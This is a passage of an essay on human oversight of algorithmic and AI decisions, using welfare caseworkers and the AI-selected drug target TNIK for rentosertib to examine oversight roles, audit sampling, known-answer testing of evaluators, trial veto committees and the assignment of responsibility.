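Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to approve it. People could still take part in individual decisions, but an agency could no longer cite their presence as proof of safety.

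The criticism fits the American exemption closely, since there the prospect of a doctor's review replaces review by the regulator. It fits the AI Act less well, because under the Commission's draft a system doesn't count as less risky just because a person is involved. But Laux and Ruschemeier find a weak point in one of the Act's exceptions, which covers systems that look for patterns in earlier human decisions and aren't meant to influence those decisions "without proper human review". The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. If it does, the system isn't high-risk, so the provider doesn't have to do anything about automation bias, even though the exception relies on the human review being proper.

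Defenders of review can answer that it has benefits that accuracy tests don't measure, such as deterring abuse. An agency that wanted to use software to cut off a disfavoured group would need the cooperation of many caseworkers, and some might refuse or talk to a journalist. This is plausible, but evidence that review prevented abuse is hard to find, and caseworkers wouldn't deter anyone if they approved letters without reading them.

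The evidence that reviewers catch gross errors is better. The workers in Allegheny County compensated for some of the wrong scores without knowing of the fault. Gross errors can also do harm, and even a hurried caseworker would probably pause at a letter demanding €400,000 from a low-income family. Green could reply that an automatic limit on the amount would stop the letter too, without the risk of fatigue. But a limit works only for errors that somebody has anticipated, while a person can also notice an absurd result that nobody expected.

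The right to appeal may be the strongest part of the defence. Under Article 22, a person can sometimes demand human intervention and give their point of view, which provides the reviewer with new information. When the family telephones to say that it reported its new income last month, the caseworker learns the one fact her screen didn't show. She can then check the other department's inbox without understanding how the software works. An official who hears an appeal can therefore be a much better judge than one who approves the same letter in a batch of two hundred.

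But appeals help only the people who make them. A family has to know that a machine was involved, understand the letter, and have the time and confidence to object before the payments stop. Those who most need the benefit may be the least able to do this. Green's demand for evidence in advance would protect them too, if somebody tested the software and its reviewers on cases like theirs.

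## Oversight roles that fit what people can judge

An appeal is easier to judge partly because the caseworker has a narrow question to answer. Other reviewers might also do better if institutions gave each of them a specific job and the means to do it, instead of asking for a general opinion on an AI output.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least seven roles. Somebody has to set the aims and criteria beforehand, confirm that the question answered is the question asked, judge how important the answer is, audit a sample of the outputs, test what happens when people act on them, hold a veto, and answer to the people affected. One person can hold several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic program and also reports its errors. But the roles need different knowledge, so someone who is good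 at one may be bad at another.

### A drug target chosen by software

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and half of untreated patients die within two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine used AI to look for a protein that a new drug could block. Its software combined data from patients' tissue with networks of interacting proteins and text from publications, clinical trials and grant applications. It ranked TNIK first among five leading candidates. A second AI program then designed molecules to block TNIK, and one of these became the drug rentosertib. The company went from choosing the target to choosing a molecule for further development in about 18 months.

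### Setting the aims and checking the question

Before the software ranked any proteins, people told it to consider only kinases, a large family of enzymes that regulate other proteins, and to filter for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule could block. A well-studied protein, or one that only an antibody could reach, had little chance of being chosen, however important it was to the disease.

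Whoever sets such criteria needs to know what patients need and what the laboratory can do, but doesn't need to know how the ranking algorithm works. The most useful evidence is a list of what each filter removes, which the team can get by running the ranking with and without that filter. It matters who sets the filter, because a company has a commercial reason to want a novel target that patients don't share: novelty helps it get a patent.

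This role fails when the criteria omit something people care about but haven't thought to write down. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a professor whose AI agent handles her correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal follows her instructions, but over a week they cut a student off from supervision. She doesn't realise that she wanted to protect students' time until she looks at the whole pattern. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to set the aims, let the agent act, inspect what it did, revise the aims and repeat. This takes regular time and attention, which they say employers can't treat as optional. In drug research, a revised criterion could also mean repeating months of laboratory work.

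Someone else should confirm that the software answered the intended question, much as mathematicians check that a formal statement matches the original claim. In the TNIK work, the question was which protein a drug should block to slow the scarring. Ren and colleagues tested their models by training them on data published before a certain date and checking whether the models could predict which targets the drug industry took up afterwards. This test is sensible, but it measures how well the software anticipates the industry's interest, and Ren and colleagues report that earlier targets for this disease had failed to yield effective treatments. A good result is therefore only indirect evidence that the software can find a protein worth blocking.

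To notice this, a reviewer has to understand both the disease and how the developers tested the score. A lung specialist who sees only the words "number 1 target" will probably miss it. People who know both subjects are scarce and expensive, but they can do this job before anyone runs an experiment, so it causes little delay.

### Importance, and who gets the credit

Doctors and patients can judge the importance of the disease fairly easily. A doctor who treats it knows how long patients live and how little the existing drugs help, and patients can say which symptoms they most want relieved. Judging whether TNIK is a better bet than the other four candidates requires a forecast, and experts were bad at forecasting the success of research ideas in the experiments by Si and colleagues. A panel asked about importance can easily start forecasting instead, or favour the protein its members already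 study. It would be better to ask the panel only which result would help patients most, and to spend money on testing two or three candidates. Testing several is expensive, but so is pursuing a wrong target, because it may not fail until a phase 2 trial years later.

Judges of importance also tend to mix up the value of a result with the credit its authors deserve. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, propose that journals certify the two separately. Reviewers would first decide whether a paper is sound, using the same standards whether a person or a machine produced it. Then they would grade the human contribution:

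- A: the best automated research system of the day could have formulated and solved the problem from the existing literature.
- B: the work needed a person at identifiable points, for example to notice that a surprising pattern came from a flaw in the data.
- C: the work needed someone to question an assumption that the whole field shared.

Each journal would publish the best work that current automated systems produce on an agreed set of problems, so that reviewers have something to compare with. A grade would stay fixed as AI improved, but in a serious dispute a challenger could test whether an automated system could have produced the work from what was known at the time. The scheme rightly doesn't depend on authors being honest about their use of AI. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 75,000 papers in which about 0.1% disclosed the use of AI, although 70% of journals required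 disclosure.

Under this scheme, a reviewer could accept the evidence on TNIK without deciding how much credit the software deserves. The grade would be harder to settle, because the best automated system for finding drug targets may have been Insilico's own. Lu and colleagues recognise a related conflict of interest: a company may hold back its best system so that its papers earn higher grades. They would require the company to disclose the gap.

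Lu and colleagues tried the scheme on only two invented submissions, which shows that the rules can be applied consistently on paper but not that reviewers would agree on the grades. The scheme still relies on today's unreliable reviewing to certify quality, and it gives reviewers more work. Lu and colleagues say it needs no new institutions, yet they want an independent body to rerun the comparison every quarter.

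### How many items an auditor has to check

The ranking of TNIK drew on far more gene measurements and published claims than anyone could check, so an auditor would have to check a random sample. Suppose that a proportion p of the items are faulty, and that she recognises a fault with probability d when she sees one. Each check then finds a fault with probability pd. The chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance that she finds at least one fault is

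1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 2% of the items are faulty and a reviewer recognises every fault, she needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If she recognises half of the faults, she needs 299 checks, and if she recognises one in five, she needs 748. Limited expertise therefore makes an audit more expensive. If every check takes an hour, an expert who recognises every fault is worth up to twice the hourly pay of a reviewer who recognises half.

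More checks don't always make up for less knowledge, however. An auditor might recognise half the faults because she always spots wrong units but never a badly chosen comparison group. The formula still gives 299 checks, but she would miss the second kind of fault even if she checked every item. A clean result is also hard to interpret if nobody knows what d is. Someone who assumes that she recognises half the faults will take 299 clean checks as good evidence that fewer than 2% of the items are faulty. But if she recognises only one in ten, she had just a 45% chance of finding any faults when 2% of the items were faulty.

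The sample has to be random, and it should include proteins that the filters removed as well as those the software recommended. The auditor also needs records to inspect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them for computer science, and found that 83% had released code. Only 38% had released step-by-step records or random seeds, which people need to reproduce a run. The same share reported any method of checking that a result was new.

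### Testing the auditor

The most direct way to estimate d is to give the auditor cases whose correct verdict is already known. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes such a *known-answer check* for AI systems that evaluate laboratory results. A chemist prepares a sound case and works out the answer independently, then makes a copy with one planted change. The AI system evaluates each version in a fresh conversation. It first gets a neutral request, then a message saying a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally a request to look for errors line by line.

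Lavinda tried this in July 2026 on the free version of ChatGPT, using one student experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid. The test included one sound case and five with planted errors, for a total of six conversations and 18 responses. ChatGPT found three of the five errors after the neutral request and all five after the second message. It found no new ones after the line-by-line request.

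One of the errors ChatGPT first missed was a volume of 2.75 litres where the experiment had used 2.75 millilitres. It took the figure literally, calculated a plausible yield of 51.2% and praised the product. After noticing the wrong unit, it still gave the yield as 51.2%, when the right answer was about 55.5%. A reviewer who spots a fault may likewise be unable to correct it, so a known-answer check should score spotting and correcting faults separately.

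The sound case matters as much as the faulty ones, because an evaluator that objected to everything would find every planted error. ChatGPT calculated the yield in the sound case correctly, but when questioned it called the melting point "almost too good", though it had no real basis for suspicion.

In this small demonstration, Lavinda ran each case once and scored the responses herself, knowing which were faulty, and some versions differed from the original in more than the one planted fact. The second message combined an appeal to authority with a request to check again, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped. Five cases are also far too few to estimate d. If we treat them as five independent tries, finding three is compatible with a d from about 15% to 95%. At a fault rate of 2%, the audit would then need between about 160 and just over 1,000 checks.

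The same method would work for people. An office could take the evidence on a well-understood protein, make a second version that reverses whether its gene is more or less active in scarred lungs, and mix the two versions into different reviewers' ordinary work. Somebody would have to prepare these cases, and reviewers would have less time for real ones. Reviewers will also probably do worse on new kinds of fault than on planted ones, because planted faults are limited to those somebody has already thought of.

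### Patients, and the power to stop

Checking the ranking cannot show whether blocking TNIK helps patients. Ren and colleagues tested rentosertib in cells and animals, and then for safety in 78 healthy volunteers. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the next trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people.

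Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, and the main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026).

The people who run such a trial need to know how to make a fair comparison, but they don't need to understand the AI, so outcome testing is especially useful for results that nobody can follow. It fails when the trial is too small or too short, or when its main measure, here lung capacity, is a poor guide to what patients want from the drug.

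People can also conclude too much about the software from a successful trial. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* treats rentosertib's progress as support for choosing targets with AI. But Ren and colleagues found that the drug also blocks other kinases involved in scarring, though less strongly than TNIK. A company deciding whether to trust the software's next ranking should care which of these effects helped patients, even if the patients themselves don't.

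The main drawback is delay. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account, says that the company now takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. It adds that this speed is worth nothing unless the drugs succeed in trials. AI can't shorten a 52-week trial, and a year is a large part of the time an untreated patient has left.

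During the trial, somebody must be able to stop the drug. The earlier patient trial recorded rare cases of liver damage. If a patient's liver tests get worse, her doctor can stop her treatment. But he doesn't know whether she is taking rentosertib or the placebo, and he sees only the patients at his own centre, so however careful he is, he can't tell whether liver problems are more common in patients taking the drug. A committee with access to everyone's data can, and it can halt the whole trial. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight of single cases and systemic oversight of patterns.

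A veto holder needs timely evidence, the skill to interpret it and the authority to act. Even then, the role can fail if two people hold it and each expects the other to act. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they applied their framework to hiring. Veto holders may also be too cautious, because people are more likely to blame them for allowing a harmful drug than for stopping a useful one. Agreeing on limits beforehand, such as a level of liver damage that triggers a review, helps with both problems.

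### Who answers, and for what

If a patient is harmed anyway, she or her family can reasonably ask why she was given the drug. The doctor who enrolled her is the easiest person to blame, although he didn't choose the target, design the molecule or see the other centres' data. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

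One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

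In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, while the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help.

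Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and that investigators had worked for months before the accidents became widely known.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a human in the loop now shifts liability to users and contractors, while the companies that supply the AI systems disclaim responsibility for later harm. *Don't blame me* (2026) adds that restricting what an overseer can do reduces her moral responsibility and, in extreme cases, leaves her as a scapegoat.

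Baum and colleagues reply that responsibility can be assigned according to the powers each role actually has. The person who sets the aims is responsible for leaving something out of them and for not inspecting the results. The provider is responsible if the system can't represent those aims or doesn't follow them. Both can be fully responsible for the same harm, since one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

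Baum and colleagues also distinguish being answerable from being to blame. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation, which may show that she did nothing wrong or had a good excuse. On their account, she owes it even for harm nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for something she had no opportunity to prevent. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm.

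This works well for someone like the professor, who chooses to use an agent and sets its instructions, but less well for the caseworker, whose employer chose the software and set her workload. Baum and colleagues say nobody should deploy a system that people can't properly oversee, but the caseworker doesn't make that decision. They concede that employers may limit what an overseer can do, and leave cases where an institution is in charge to later work. Newspapers and courts may also ignore the difference between owing an explanation and deserving blame. Employers could reduce this risk by writing down, before anything goes wrong, what each person can see and stop.

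For rentosertib, the company should answer for the filters and the ranking, the safety committee for letting the trial continue, and the doctor for what he told the patient and how he monitored her. He probably can't explain why the software chose TNIK, but he can explain what the animal tests and earlier trials found, which is more relevant to whether she should have taken the drug. The patient also needs a recognised right to ask, and often needs practical help to use it. This costs money and slows decisions, and it doesn't settle who should pay compensation.

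All seven roles depend on skills that people may lose once machines do most of the work. Elish describes the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Two of its three pilots had little experience outside highly automated aircraft, and lost skill may be one reason the crew didn't recover from a stall. Biologists who only check software's lists of targets could also lose the ability to tell when a list is wrong. A company could have them rank some proteins themselves before they see the software's list. They would be slower and often less accurate than the software, but they would stay in practice, and the company would have an independent list to compare with the software's.
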